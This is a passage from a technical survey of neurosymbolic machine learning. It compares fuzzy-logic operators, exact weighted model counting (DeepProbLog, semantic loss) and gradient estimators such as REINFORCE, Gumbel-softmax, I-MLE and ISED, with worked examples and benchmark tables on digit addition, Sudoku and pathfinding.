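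Using both sets of rules together gave the best result, 98.0%. Van Krieken and colleagues point out that ladder networks, which use no logical rules, had reached 98.9% with only 100 labelled pictures.

Later comparisons mostly support the product when all the operators come from one family. *Time to Reason* (2026) tested rules about sequences, where "always" is an "and" over every time step. The product gave the most useful gradients, while Gödel's results became worse and more erratic as the formulas grew. *The DeepLog Neurosymbolic Machine* (2025) also found the product generally best among fuzzy operators. But on some tasks adding handwritten numbers, the product failed to find the best solution in two of ten runs, because it treats different ways of reaching an answer as independent.

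### Logical laws and learning

The best mixtures of operators in the digit experiments break ordinary laws of logic. For example, with a generalised mean for "there exists", a scene with one certainly red object and two certainly not red gets a value of only 0.58 for "some object is red". The value reaches 1 only if every object is certainly red.

When soft operators break a law of classical logic, two logically equivalent ways of writing a rule can have different values and different gradients, so a programmer has to think about the wording of a rule as well as its meaning. Taking "and", "or" and an S-implication from one t-norm preserves some equivalences, such as De Morgan's laws, but not all of them. Under Łukasiewicz, for example, "a or a" has the value 1 when a is 0.5.

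Some of this conflict is unavoidable. Suppose we insist that "a and a" always equals $a$, so that filtering by "red" twice changes nothing. For any $a \le b$, the properties of a t-norm then give

$$a = T(a,a) \le T(a,b) \le T(a,1) = a$$

so $T(a,b)$ must be the minimum, which is single-passing. Anyone who wants this law and a gradient for both inputs must give up one of the properties that define a t-norm. Rinaldi and Serafini's library includes an "and" that can be set close to $\sqrt{ab}$, which keeps the law and reaches both inputs. But joining 0.5 with a certain truth then gives about 0.71 instead of 0.5.

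Another advantage of the minimum is that rounding every score to true or false before running a program of minimums and maximums gives the same answer as rounding the result, except for ties at 0.5. The product lacks this property, since 0.6 and 0.7 both round to true but their product, 0.42, rounds to false.

Machine learning researchers have also designed logics specifically to suit gradient-based learning. *A Foundation for Differentiable Logics using Dependent Type Theory* (2026) contrasts these with fuzzy logics, whose algebra is much better understood. One design goal is "shadow-lifting", which roughly means that improving any part of an "and" improves the whole. The product is the only t-norm in *Quantitative Linear Logic for Neuro-Symbolic Learning and Verification* (2026) with this property. In that paper's experiments, fuzzy logics consistently did worse than logics designed to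 have the property, although the range of numbers each logic uses may explain part of the difference.

### Repairs in Logic Tensor Networks

Logic Tensor Networks (LTN) is a framework in which a programmer writes rules in logic, neural networks supply the scores for words such as "raven", and training makes the rules as true as possible. Before multiplying, its "stable product" operators replace each score $a$ with $(1-\epsilon)a + \epsilon$, where $\epsilon$ is a small number. With $\epsilon = 0.01$, a score of 0 becomes 0.01, so when both scores are 0, the derivative of the product is about 0.01 instead of 0. That is still small, and the new function is no longer a t-norm. For "for all" and "there exists", the stable version uses generalised means.

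*logLTN* (Badreddine, Serafini and Spranger, 2023) does the whole calculation in logarithms, so that "for all" need not be the outermost operator in a formula. "And" becomes a sum, and "for all" becomes an average of logarithms. "Or" and "there exists" become the logarithm of a generalised mean. A more familiar smooth maximum sometimes produced truth values of around 150, although they should not exceed 1.

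They compared the operators on three tasks. The first was to sort 801 cancer samples into five clusters using only rules. The second was to learn to read digits from the sums of two-digit numbers. Like the concept learner's task, it provides answers but no labels for the parts. The third was to identify objects and their parts in photographs, with labels for 5% of the training data. The clustering scores measure agreement with the true cancer types, where 1 is perfect agreement. The scores for the other two tasks are percentages.

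| Operators | Clustering | Sums, 1,500 examples | Sums, 15,000 examples | Object types |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Product, with logarithm for "for all" | 0.37 | 88.4 | 95.4 | 53.4 |
| Stable product, $p = 2$ | 0.71 | 62.8 | 80.3 | 1.9 |
| Stable product, $p = 6$ | 0.62 | 30.5 | 95.1 | 34.5 |
| logLTN | 0.71 | 88.3 | 95.6 | 55.5 |
| logLTN with a plain maximum | 0.35 | 48.4 | 80.8 | not tested |

LogLTN was the only version that did well throughout, though on the sums it only matched the ordinary product. The plain maximum did badly, as expected of a single-passing operator. Some of the low averages on the sums come from runs that varied widely. For the stable product with 1,500 examples, the standard deviation was over 34 points.

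The product did poorly at clustering because it adds up logarithms, so a rule about 801 samples counts for far more than a rule about five clusters. As a result, the network failed to meet the requirement that every cluster contain a sample. Averaging gives both rules equal weight.

The 1.9% for object types is an example of denying the premise. One rule, for instance, was that a part of a bottle must be a cap or a body. With the stable product at $p = 2$, the network classified objects as types with few rules, such as background, and predicted that no object was part of another. It learned almost nothing about the photographs, yet broke the rules about parts only 1,196 times on average, compared with 10,708 for logLTN.

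De Morgan's laws do not hold in LogLTN, because it combines the product for "and" with a form of maximum for "or". If two statements each have the value 0.5, "not both" is 0.75, but the equivalent "one or the other is false" is 0.5 with a plain maximum. Badreddine and colleagues first rewrite every rule so that "not" applies only to single words. They prove that, with the plain product and maximum, this rewriting can lower a rule's value but never raise it.

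Rinaldi and Serafini's structural Logic Tensor Networks (sLTN) extends the framework to data with an internal order, such as the frames of a video. A programmer can write that once a digit is complete in one frame, it stays complete in the next, and can choose a different "for all" for frames than for videos. The library can also keep the gradients of the rules separate and reduce conflicts between them before updating the network. Its default is the stable product with the Goguen implication. This is surprising because Goguen scored 93.6% in van Krieken and colleagues' digit test, below the 95.18% from labels alone. Stabilising it limits how much the derivative explodes near 0, but the derivative is still zero when $a \le c$. Rinaldi and Serafini give worked examples but no benchmark results, and say that systematic testing is still to come.

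## Exact probabilities and what they cost

Each soft operator so far computes the value of a statement from the values of its parts, and no operator that works this way can always give the right probability. Suppose an object has a 0.5 chance of being red. "It is red or it is not red" is certainly true, while "it is red or it is red" has a probability of 0.5. In both cases the inputs to "or" are 0.5 and 0.5, so any such "or" returns the same number for both statements and is wrong about at least one of them. The maximum returns 0.5, the Łukasiewicz "or" returns 1, and the product rule returns 0.75, which is wrong for both.

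The gradient is wrong too. The statement that an object "is red or is not red" gives no information, so training on it should change nothing. But if the probability of red is 0.6, the maximum gives a value of 0.6 and a derivative of 1, while the product rule gives 0.76 and 0.2. Training with either rule would raise the network's probability for red.

### Adding up possible worlds

Keeping the logic exact and attaching probabilities only to basic facts avoids this problem. Basic facts are those a network recognises directly, such as "object 1 is red". In a possible world, every basic fact is either true or false, so an exact executor can run the program there and get a definite answer. The probability of "yes" is the total probability of the worlds in which the answer is yes.

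In logic, a world that makes a formula true is a model of that formula, so this total has the name weighted model count (WMC). If fact $i$ has probability $p_i$ and the facts are independent, the count for a formula $\varphi$ is

$$\text{WMC}(\varphi) = \sum_{w \text{ makes } \varphi \text{ true}}\ \prod_{i \text{ true in } w} p_i \prod_{i \text{ false in } w} (1-p_i)$$

Maene and colleagues illustrate this with the formula "(a or b) and (not b or c)", where a has probability 0.5, b 0.1 and c 0.25. Four of the eight possible worlds make it true:

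| a | b | c | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| true | false | false | 0.5 × 0.9 × 0.75 = 0.3375 |
| true | false | true | 0.5 × 0.9 × 0.25 = 0.1125 |
| true | true | true | 0.5 × 0.1 × 0.25 = 0.0125 |
| false | true | true | 0.5 × 0.1 × 0.25 = 0.0125 |
| *Total* | | | 0.475 |

The product rule gives 0.55 for the first bracket and 0.925 for the second, so its answer is about 0.509. That would be right if the brackets were independent, but they share b, which helps to make one true and the other false, so they are true together less often than the product rule implies. Minimum and maximum give 0.5.

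The product rules are exact when each basic fact is used only once, while counting worlds is exact even when facts are reused. In the earlier scene with two blocks and two spheres, counting worlds gives the correct answer of 1 instead of the soft executor's 0.5, provided the description states that exactly one block is the cube.

Only the reasoning is exact. The count treats the network's probabilities as correct and assumes the facts are independent, an assumption that matters again in the later discussion of wrongly learned concepts.

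### From a formula to a circuit

Thirty facts give more than a billion possible worlds, so listing every world is rarely practical. Solvers instead rewrite the formula in a form that makes the sum easy to compute, a step called knowledge compilation.

In the example it helps to split on b. If b is true, the formula reduces to c, and if b is false, it reduces to a. The formula therefore means the same as "(b and c) or (not b and a)". In this version one can simply replace "and" with multiplication and "or" with addition:

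$$0.1 \times 0.25 + 0.9 \times 0.5 = 0.475$$

This would not have worked on the original formula. As Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2017) explain in *A Semantic Loss Function for Deep Learning with Symbolic Knowledge*, it depends on two properties. The two sides of an "or" must never be true together, so that their probabilities can be added, and the two sides of an "and" must share no facts, so that their probabilities can be multiplied. The result is an arithmetic circuit, a network of additions and multiplications. One pass up the circuit computes the probability, and one pass back down computes the derivatives for all the facts. Both passes take time proportional to the size of the circuit, which can be much smaller than the number of worlds because parts of the circuit can reuse the same intermediate results.

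The derivatives in the small example show how much this can matter:

| Method | Value | Derivative for a | Derivative for b | Derivative for c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact count | 0.475 | 0.90 | −0.25 | 0.10 |
| Product rules | 0.509 | 0.83 | +0.05 | 0.06 |
| Minimum and maximum | 0.500 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

The product rule's value is only about 7% too high, but its derivative with respect to b has the wrong sign, so training towards "true" would raise b when it should lower it.

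### Learning digits from their sums

Manhaeve, Dumančić and colleagues (2018), in *DeepProbLog*, joined neural networks to ProbLog, a logic programming language in which facts have probabilities. In DeepProbLog, a network supplies some of those probabilities. Their main test was to learn to read handwritten digits from sums. Each training example has two pictures and the sum of the digits they show, such as 8 for a 3 and a 5, but neither picture has a label of its own. The program needs only one rule:

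`addition(X,Y,Z) :- digit(X,N1), digit(Y,N2), Z is N1+N2.`

Pictures X and Y add up to Z if X shows N1, Y shows N2 and Z is N1 plus N2. The network supplies the probabilities for `digit`. Each picture shows one of ten digits, so there are 100 possible worlds.

A worked example comes from Manhaeve, Dumančić and colleagues (2019), in *Neural Probabilistic Logic Programming in DeepProbLog*, the longer version of the paper. The pictures show 0 and 1, and the sum is 1. For the first picture, the network gives 0.8 to the digit 0 and 0.1 to the digit 1. For the second it gives them 0.2 and 0.6. ProbLog first works out which facts could matter, and since no larger digit can be part of a sum of 1, it drops the rest. It then turns the remaining rules into a formula, compiles the formula into a circuit and evaluates it:

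$$0.8 \times 0.6 + 0.1 \times 0.2 = 0.50$$

The combination 0 + 1 accounts for 0.48 of this 0.50, so the probability that the first picture shows a 0, given the sum, rises from 0.8 to 0.96. The gradient for that digit's input to the softmax is the difference, 0.16, by the same posterior-minus-prior rule as before.

To get derivatives, DeepProbLog attaches them to every number in the circuit. Each value becomes a pair $(p, p')$ of a probability and its derivative. Addition adds both parts, and multiplication follows the product rule of calculus:

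$$(p, p') \otimes (q, q') = (pq,\; p'q + pq')$$

One pass up the circuit then gives both the probability of the sum and its derivatives with respect to the network's outputs. Ordinary backpropagation carries the error back through the network.

Most sums are consistent with several pairs of digits. A sum of 13, for example, could come from any of six ordered pairs. But a sum of 0 or 18 determines both digits, which probably helps an untrained network start learning.

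Manhaeve and colleagues compared DeepProbLog with an ordinary neural network that took both pictures as input and output one of the 19 possible sums. The table shows the percentage of test sums each predicted correctly.

| Training examples | Ordinary network | DeepProbLog |
|---|---|---|
| 30,000 | 93.5 | 97.2 |
| 3,000 | 78.3 | 92.2 |
| 300 | 23.6 | 67.2 |

The ordinary network has to learn 100 combinations of digits, while DeepProbLog only has to learn ten digits because its program already includes the rule for addition. With 300 examples, DeepProbLog's results varied widely between runs, with a standard deviation of 25 points. Manhaeve and colleagues reused the trained digit reader in a program that adds two-digit numbers. Without further training, it got 93.4% of the sums right, close to the 95.2% for a reader trained on that task.

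A probabilistic program can also represent unreliable labels. When Manhaeve and colleagues replaced 80% of the training sums with random numbers, the ordinary network scored 8.8% and DeepProbLog 46.4%. They then added a rule under which a label might be random, with an unknown probability. That version scored 73.2% and estimated the share of random labels at 80.3%.

Preparing a circuit took longer than using it. For single digits, preparation took about 0.01 seconds per example, and running the network and the circuit took 0.002 seconds. For a simplified poker game, the largest program tested, the times were 1.3 and 0.05 seconds. But the circuit depends on the program and the answer, not on the pictures, so 19 stored circuits cover every single-digit sum. Only the probabilities change as the network learns.

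### The same count as a loss

Xu and colleagues used the weighted model count to teach a network a rule about its own outputs. Their semantic loss is the negative logarithm of the probability that the outputs satisfy the rule. One such rule is that a picture of a digit belongs to exactly one of ten classes, which is true even if nobody has labelled the picture. The probability of 0.572 for "exactly one red cube" in an earlier example is a weighted model count, and its semantic loss would be −log 0.572 ≈ 0.56.

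Exact probabilities solve the problem of wording from the last section. Two logically equivalent formulas are true in the same worlds, so they have the same loss and gradient. Xu and colleagues also tried two ways of writing "exactly one" in fuzzy logic. One always had the value 1, and the other stayed within 0.01 of 1, so the network could learn nothing from either.

With 100 labelled digits and many unlabelled ones, the semantic loss raised accuracy from 78.5% to 98.4%. An older penalty for uncertain predictions reached 96.3%, so much of the gain came from making the network's predictions more confident. That penalty has no obvious extension to more complex rules. One such rule requires the chosen edges of a small grid to form a path between two given points. On this task, the semantic loss raised the share of predictions that were valid paths from 7% to 70%. The share that exactly matched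 the correct shortest path rose from 6% to 29%, although accuracy on individual edges fell from 86% to 83%.

The semantic loss works with a fixed list of true-or-false facts. *A Mathematical Framework and a Suite of Learning Techniques for Neural-Symbolic Systems* (2024) points out that DeepProbLog is more expressive because its rules can apply to any object. Both approaches ultimately turn the problem into a count over basic facts.

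A loss also only encourages a network to follow the rule. A system can guarantee compliance by setting the probability of every forbidden output to zero and dividing the remaining probabilities by the weighted model count, so that they add up to 1. *Auto-Formalizing Neuro-Symbolic Predictors* (Bortolotti, Chen and colleagues, 2026) uses a layer that does this alongside the semantic loss, and compiles the rules into circuits for both.

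### Why the gradient is as hard as the count

For some formulas, no one knows how to find a small circuit. Weighted model counting is #P-complete, so it is as hard as any problem of counting solutions that are each easy to check. All known methods take exponential time in the worst case.

Training needs only the gradient, so one might hope to avoid the count. Maene and colleagues prove that this is impossible in general. Take any fact $x$ with probability $p$, and split the count according to whether $x$ is true:

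$$\text{WMC}(\varphi) = p\,\text{WMC}(\varphi \mid x) + (1-p)\,\text{WMC}(\varphi \mid \text{not } x)$$

Neither of the counts on the right depends on $p$, so the derivative with respect to $p$ is the difference between them. Any method that can compute these counts can therefore find a derivative by computing two of them. In the small example, the count is 0.25 if b is true and 0.5 if b is false, so the derivative is 0.25 − 0.5 = −0.25, as in the table.

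For the other direction, we can add a new fact $t$ and require it to be true as well. The new formula has a count of zero if $t$ is false and the original count if $t$ is true, so its derivative with respect to $t$ is the original count. A fast way to compute derivatives would therefore also be a fast way to count, so the gradient is #P-complete too.

Gradient descent can tolerate some error, but good approximations are also hard to compute. Maene and colleagues show that it is NP-hard to find estimates that are very likely to be within a fixed percentage of the true value. Such an estimate must distinguish zero from any positive number, however small. An estimate of the derivative for $t$ would therefore show whether any world makes the formula true, and deciding this is the standard example of an NP-complete problem.

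### When sampling starts to work

An approach that needs less computation is to draw worlds at random according to the network's probabilities and check the answer in each. This is nearly useless when the network is untrained. Suppose the pictures show 1720 + 2196 and the label is 3916. If the network gives every digit the same probability, only 3,917 of the 100 million possible pairs of numbers have the right sum, so about one sample in 25,500 succeeds.

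Maene and colleagues trained a network on four-digit sums using exact gradients, and compared them with sampled gradients as the network learned. The sampled gradients were poor at first but became close to the exact ones after about 700 training steps.

They also prove a condition under which this must happen. Suppose that a set of facts, including $x$, guarantees the answer, and that the probability of this set is higher, by some fixed margin, than the answer's probability when $x$ is false. The derivative for $x$ is then at least as large as the margin, and because it isn't tiny, a moderate number of samples is enough to estimate it.

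Sampling may not work until the network is nearly trained. In the worst case, only one world gives the right answer, and each fact that the network has not yet got right at least halves the chance of drawing that world. Twenty such facts bring the chance below one in a million, even if the network has learned all the others. Labelling some of the concepts directly may therefore not be enough to make sampling work on a large problem.

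Fast approximations did badly in practice too. Maene and colleagues tested them on 33 of their competition formulas, all of which had fewer than 1,000 variables and were easy for exact solvers. They tried to adjust the probabilities until each formula was very likely to be true. None of the fast methods, including the product rule, succeeded consistently, even when 90% of the variables started with the right values.

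### Keeping the likeliest proofs

One way to reduce the computation is to ignore unlikely explanations. *Scallop* (2023) describes a language based on Datalog, a logic language related to database queries, that gives up DeepProbLog's exact probabilities to handle larger problems. Its main method tracks proofs, which are sets of basic facts that are enough to establish a conclusion, such as "the first picture is a 5 and the second is an 8" for a sum of 13. Whenever the program combines two conclusions, Scallop keeps only the $k$ most probable proofs of the result. It then computes a probability from those proofs.

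In the worked example with a sum of 1, keeping only one proof lowers the probability slightly, from 0.50 to 0.48. The loss is larger at the start of training. If an untrained network gives every pair of digits a probability of 0.01, the six pairs that add up to 13 have a total probability of 0.06, and exact training raises the probabilities of all six equally. With $k = 1$, training raises the probability of only one pair, perhaps 4 and 9, even if the pictures show 5 and 8. Training could then keep reinforcing a wrong first guess until other sums contradict it.

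Maene and colleagues tested this method when they compared gradients on traffic rules. With 100 proofs, chosen to cover as much of the probability as possible, its gradients had a cosine similarity of 0.69 to the exact gradients. The product rule scored well above that and takes much less computation.

Some problems need only one proof, though. In Pathfinder, a system must tell whether dashed lines connect two dots in a picture. A neural network estimates which neighbouring cells of a grid are connected, and a short program looks for a path between the dots. Each path is a proof, and one good path is enough to answer "yes". *Lobster* (Biberstein, Devietti and colleagues, 2025) reports that the combined system learned from yes-or-no answers alone and reached 87.4%, compared with 71.4% for a purely neural system.

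### Training a network to do the counting

A second neural network can also estimate the count. *A-NeSI* (van Krieken, Thanapalasingam and colleagues, 2022) trains a predictor that takes a set of digit probabilities and returns the probability of each possible sum. To train it without pictures, the system makes up digit probabilities, samples digits from them, adds the digits exactly, and trains the predictor to give that sum a high probability. The digit reader then learns from real pictures and their sums by backpropagation through the predictor.

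The next table shows the percentage of correct sums for numbers of different lengths. The last row gives the percentage that a reader with 99% accuracy on single digits would achieve.

| System | 1 digit | 2 digits | 4 digits | 15 digits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepProbLog | 97.2 | 95.2 | timed out | timed out |
| A-NeSI, digits added exactly at the end | 97.7 | 96.0 | 92.6 | 75.9 |
| A-NeSI, sum taken from the predictor | 97.7 | 96.0 | 92.5 | 54.7 |
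| Reader with 99% accuracy | 98.0 | 96.1 | 92.3 | 74.0 |

A-NeSI's digit reader stayed accurate even with 15 digits, although the predictor used to train it got nearly half the sums wrong. Evidently, an imperfect estimate of the count can still give useful gradients.

DeepProbLog's running time grew about a hundredfold with each added digit. Van Krieken and colleagues point out that two two-digit numbers can add up to 135 in 64 ways, and that exact inference on 15 digits would mean listing about $10^{15}$ options. A program that lists whole numbers would have to do this, but one that adds column by column from right to left only has to remember whether there is a carry. Each column then has at most 20 cases, so 15 columns have at most 300. The hardness results are about the worst case, and digit addition is far from it. Maene and colleagues used exact gradients on four-digit sums, where DeepProbLog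 had timed out.

Van Krieken and colleagues had less success on problems with less convenient structure. One task was to judge whether a grid of handwritten digits was a valid Sudoku. A-NeSI scored 89.7% on 4 × 4 grids, compared with 86.7% for exact inference. On 9 × 9 grids exact inference was infeasible, and A-NeSI scored 62%, where guessing would give 50%. Another task was to find the route with the lowest total weight across a video game map. A-NeSI's accuracy fell from 95% on 12 × 12 maps to 17% on 30 × 30 maps. Adding sampled gradients raised accuracy on the 30 × 30 maps to 68% on average, but four of the ten runs stayed at about 25%.

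The invented probabilities also need to cover enough cases. When van Krieken and colleagues trained the predictor only on probabilities from the digit reader, accuracy on 15-digit numbers fell to 0.03%. An untrained reader gives every digit about the same probability, so the predictor learned to ignore its input.

### Moving the logic to graphics processors

Neural networks usually run on graphics processors (GPUs), while most logic engines run on ordinary processors. Lobster, built by Biberstein and colleagues, runs unmodified Scallop programs on a GPU. Over eight applications it was on average 5.3 times as fast as Scallop, and in the best case more than 100 times as fast. On Pathfinder, training time fell only from 41 hours to 32, presumably because the neural network takes up a large part of the time in both systems. Lobster keeps only the most likely proof when it computes gradients,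 which suits a GPU because the compiler can work out in advance how much memory a proof may need.

*XLOG* (Dubrovin, Pospelov and Sabitov, 2026), a white paper from the company Brainyblaze Dynamics, describes an engine that does the exact count on a GPU. Before using a circuit, the engine checks that the circuit is equivalent to the formula it came from. On digit addition, XLOG reached 95.6% accuracy and Scallop 94.7%. Storing circuits for reuse made training 2.74 times as fast, but DeepProbLog had already used the same idea in 2019, without a GPU.

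For exact inference, XLOG was slower than ProbLog2, the older engine underneath DeepProbLog. Dubrovin and colleagues found that moving data between processors took only about 10% of a training step on digit addition, so keeping everything on the GPU could save little time on that task. They expect larger gains when a big program runs many times with the same circuit. But if the circuit grows exponentially, even a processor a hundred times as fast would let DeepProbLog handle only about one more digit.

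## Training through a program that stays exact

A system with an exact executor does not necessarily have to learn its concepts from labels, even though a threshold stops the gradient. Training requires information about how the error changes with the network's parameters, and backpropagating through the program is only one way to get it. Susskind and colleagues gave the blocked gradient as the reason one such system had to learn its concepts from labels. *Challenges, Opportunities, and Misconceptions in Neurosymbolic AI* (Marra, Genevès and colleagues, 2026) lists the belief that the symbolic part must be differentiable as a common misconception in the field.

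In the first example, the network gave a shadowed red cube a score of 0.30 for "red", and the exact executor counted one red cube instead of two. Suppose the system samples whether the cube is red instead of thresholding the score, so that the cube counts as red in 30% of runs. Each run still returns either 1 or 2, but the chance of the right answer is now 0.30, and it rises to 0.31 if the score does. This probability therefore changes with small changes in the score, which the thresholded answer did not.

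Valentin, Genevès and colleagues (2026) state in *DPNL* that, for any program, the probability of an answer is a weighted model count, which is a sum of products of the network's probabilities. The program only determines which products belong in the sum, so it does not need to be differentiable.

### Rewarding the guesses that work

REINFORCE, which trained the concept learner's parser, can also train concepts. Instead of sampling a program, the system draws a value for every concept from the network's probabilities, and a right answer makes the drawn values more probable. With $z$ for the drawn values, the gradient is an average over many draws:

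$$\nabla P(\text{right}) = \mathbb{E}_z\big[\mathbb{1}(\text{program}(z)\text{ is right})\,\nabla \log P(z)\big]$$

For the shadowed cube, 30% of the runs succeed. Each success contributes the derivative of log p at p = 0.30, which is 1/0.30 ≈ 3.33, and each failure contributes zero, so the average over all runs is 0.30 × (1/0.30) = 1, which is the true slope.

REINFORCE only requires that the program can run, and it keeps the program's logic exact. In the earlier scene with two blocks and two spheres, each draw picks one block as the cube, and the exact program always finds a sphere of the same colour, so it answers "yes" every time, while the soft executor returned 0.5.

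The weakness is noise, which gets worse as the number of concepts grows. An untrained network rarely guesses right, as with the four-digit sums in the previous section. If it gives every digit the same probability, at most one guess in $10^n$ gives the right sum of two $n$-digit numbers, because for each first number, at most one second number produces that sum.

| Digits to guess | Best chance that one guess gives the right sum | Chance of any success in 100 guesses |
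|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 in 10 | over 99.9% |
| 4 | 1 in 100 | 63% |
| 8 | 1 in 10,000 | 1% |
| 16 | 1 in 100 million | 0.0001% |

With eight digits and 100 guesses per example, the sampled gradient is exactly zero for at least 99% of the examples.

Adding up a row of single digits causes a different problem. The chance of guessing the most likely sum of $d$ digits is about $0.14/\sqrt{d}$, which is still nearly 1% for 256 digits, but a right sum contains little information about any one digit. The average sum of 256 random digits is 1,152. If the label is 1,198, a high but unremarkable value, the probability that a given digit is a 9 rises only from 0.100 to about 0.110. Detecting such a small change takes many successful guesses.

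A soft model can help REINFORCE at this early stage. Liu, Lu and Mou (2023), in *Weakly Supervised Reasoning by Neuro-Symbolic Approaches*, trained a network to write short programs that look up answers in a table of ten rows and ten columns. A random four-step program is right about once in 13 million tries, but a random answer is right once in 100, so most early rewards go to wrong programs. With REINFORCE alone, 75.8% of the answers and 49.5% of the programs were right. Liu and colleagues then trained a differentiable neural network on the same questions and used the columns it attended to as the first labels for the exact system. After further training with REINFORCE, 99.8% of the answers and 97.6% of the programs were right.

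### Giving the threshold a slope

With the straight-through estimator, the program still runs on thresholded verdicts, but the backward pass treats the threshold as if its output equaled its input. This makes the threshold's derivative 1 instead of 0. For the shadowed cube, the derivatives were −2 for the loss, 1 for the count and 0 for the threshold. Replacing the 0 with 1 makes their product −2, so gradient descent raises the score until it passes 0.5. It stops there because the count is then right and the loss is zero.

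This shortcut only passes the error signal through the threshold, so every later step still needs a useful derivative when its inputs are 0 or 1. A count has one, but an exact comparison such as "more red cubes than spheres" does not. If a filter multiplies the outputs for "red" and "cube", and the network wrongly classifies a red cube as neither, both derivatives are zero and the error isn't corrected.

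Gumbel-softmax replaces a random choice with a smooth approximation. Adding a particular kind of random noise, $\epsilon_j$, to the score $\theta_j$ of each option and taking the highest total is an exact way to draw from the softmax probabilities. Gumbel-softmax adds the same noise but takes a softmax of the totals, with a temperature τ that controls how close the result is to a definite choice:

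$$z_i = \frac{\exp((\theta_i+\epsilon_i)/\tau)}{\sum_j \exp((\theta_j+\epsilon_j)/\tau)}$$

Suppose the noisy scores for red, brown and green are 1.0, 0.5 and 0. At τ = 1 the result is (0.51, 0.31, 0.19), and the slope for red is 0.25. At τ = 0.1 red gets 0.993, but its slope falls to 0.07. At τ = 0.05 the slope is below 0.001. A nearly exact choice therefore passes back almost no gradient. The program also has to accept fractions during training, so it becomes exact only afterwards.

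Friede and Niepert, in *Efficient Learning of Discrete-Continuous Computation Graphs* (2021), prove that the gradient for an option is at most proportional to the option's current value, so an option the network has stopped using is hard to bring back. They trained a system to recognise digits and learn addition at the same time, and found that it tended to put two different digits in one category. With fixed settings, its accuracy never rose above 70%. Increasing the noise during training, with the temperature unchanged, helped it overcome this problem.

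### Asking a solver twice

Some programs contain a solver, which searches a large set of possibilities for the one with the highest score. An example is a route planner that finds the cheapest path across a map. Implicit maximum likelihood estimation (I-MLE) estimates a gradient by running the solver twice. Minervini, Franceschi and Niepert (2022), in *Adaptive Perturbation-Based Gradient Estimation for Discrete Latent Variable Models*, give the formula, in which MAP is the solver and $z$ its first solution:

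$$\nabla_\theta L \approx \frac{1}{\lambda}\Big[\text{MAP}(\theta+\epsilon) - \text{MAP}\big(\theta+\epsilon-\lambda \nabla_z L\big)\Big]$$

The method adds noise to the scores, solves the problem, and computes how the loss would change if each part of the solution changed. It then shifts the scores by λ in the direction that lowers the loss and solves again. The difference between the two solutions is the gradient estimate.

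The simplest solver picks the higher of two scores. Suppose the shadowed cube has a score of 1.0 for "brown" and 0.8 for "red", and the loss has a derivative of +1 for choosing brown and −1 for choosing red. We can leave out the noise. With λ = 0.05 the scores become 0.95 and 0.85, so the solver still picks brown and the estimate is zero. With λ = 0.5 they become 0.5 and 1.3, so the solver switches to red. The estimate is then +2 for brown and −2 for red, and gradient descent lowers the brown score and raises the red one.

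A small λ usually gives a gradient estimate of zero, and a large one gives a biased estimate. Minervini and colleagues adjust λ during training so that each example yields about one nonzero gradient entry on average. On a small artificial problem, I-MLE estimated the gradient better from 1,000 samples than REINFORCE did from 100,000. *Discrete Subgraph Sampling for Interpretable Graph based Visual Question Answering* (2024) describes I-MLE as a generalisation of the straight-through estimator, since both start from the derivative of the loss with respect to a discrete choice.

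I-MLE therefore needs a solver and a loss that is differentiable in the solution. The video game maps from the previous section meet both conditions, because the label marks every cell on the best route. In a comparison by Seibt and colleagues, I-MLE found the right route on 93.4% of the 30 × 30 maps, with little variation between runs, while A-NeSI averaged about 68%. But Seibt and colleagues could not use I-MLE to judge Sudoku grids, because finding the most probable valid grid takes too long.

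### Working back from the answer

Abductive learning uses the program to create labels. Suppose the network reads two digits as 3 and 6, but their sum should be 8. The system looks for a small revision that fits, such as 2 + 6 or 3 + 5, and uses the network's probabilities to choose between them. If the second picture could easily be a 5, the system labels it as a 5 and trains the network in the ordinary way. No gradient passes through the program, but there must be a way to find inputs that produce a given output, so these systems often use the logic programming language Prolog.

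Choosing one set of labels is risky when several fit. The alternative is to use the posterior probabilities as soft labels, which match backpropagation when the reasoning is exact. Seibt and colleagues compared soft labels with hard labels, which keep only the most probable explanation. The task was again to learn digits from the sum of two numbers, and all three systems reasoned column by column. The table shows the percentage of correct sums.

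| Digits in each number | Backpropagation through the reasoning | Soft labels | Hard labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 92.2 | 92.5 | 33.4 |
| 15 | 72.8 | 74.9 | 30.4 |
| 100 | 11.6 | 9.2 | 0.0 |

On the two shorter tasks, results with hard labels varied by more than 30 points between runs, which suggests that some runs got stuck on a wrong first guess. With 100 digits, soft labels also cut training time from 36 minutes to 8.5 and memory use from 91 gigabytes to 36, because the computer didn't have to store the reasoning steps for a backward pass.

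When exact posteriors are too hard to compute, the system can draw concept values at random and keep those that give the right answer. Seibt and colleagues show that this gives the REINFORCE gradient divided by the probability of the answer, so it also works poorly when successes are rare. They therefore tried partial credit, where a guess at two numbers gets more weight if more digits of its sum are right, and a Sudoku grid gets more if fewer pairs of digits clash. On 4 × 4 grids this reached 86.3% in 1.4 minutes of training, compared with 89.7% in 21 minutes for a more careful approximation. On 9 × 9 grids it reached only 53.3%, little better than guessing. Partial credit also requires someone to break the program's condition into parts.

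### Ordinary code and calls to a language model

Some programs have no soft version. They may call a language model on another company's computers, or use a Python library that nobody wants to rewrite as logic. *Data-Efficient Learning with Neural Programs* (Solko-Breslin, Choi and colleagues, 2024) introduces a method for such programs called ISED, short for "infer, sample, estimate, descend". ISED runs the program on sampled inputs and treats the results as a small table of rules, which it can soften.

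Their worked example uses only the digits 0, 1 and 2. The network gives the first picture probabilities of (0.1, 0.6, 0.3) and the second (0.2, 0.1, 0.7), and the right sum is 3. Suppose the system samples 1 + 2, 1 + 0 and 2 + 1. The results give three rules, such as "if the digits are 1 and 2, the answer is 3". ISED adds up the probabilities of the samples behind each answer:

$$P(3) \approx 0.6 \times 0.7 + 0.3 \times 0.1 = 0.45, \qquad P(1) \approx 0.6 \times 0.2 = 0.12$$

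The exact values are 0.45 and 0.13. ISED then normalises its estimates, compares them with the right answer and backpropagates through this short calculation. REINFORCE would not use the sample that gave 1, while ISED also lowers the probability of the digits in that sample.

In one test, a network described the margin, shape and texture of a leaf, and GPT-4 named the species from the description. In another, a network listed the objects in a photograph, and GPT-4 named the type of room. Each sampling method could run the program 100 times per training example. The table shows accuracy in per cent.

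| Task | ISED | A-NeSI | IndeCateR | REINFORCE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leaf species, with GPT-4 | 80.0 | 72.4 | 69.2 | 53.8 |
| Room type, with GPT-4 | 68.6 | 61.5 | 12.7 | 12.2 |
| Handwritten formulas, in Python | 97.3 | 3.1 | 95.1 | 88.3 |
| Sum of four digits | 94.1 | 78.1 | 92.6 | 13.8 |
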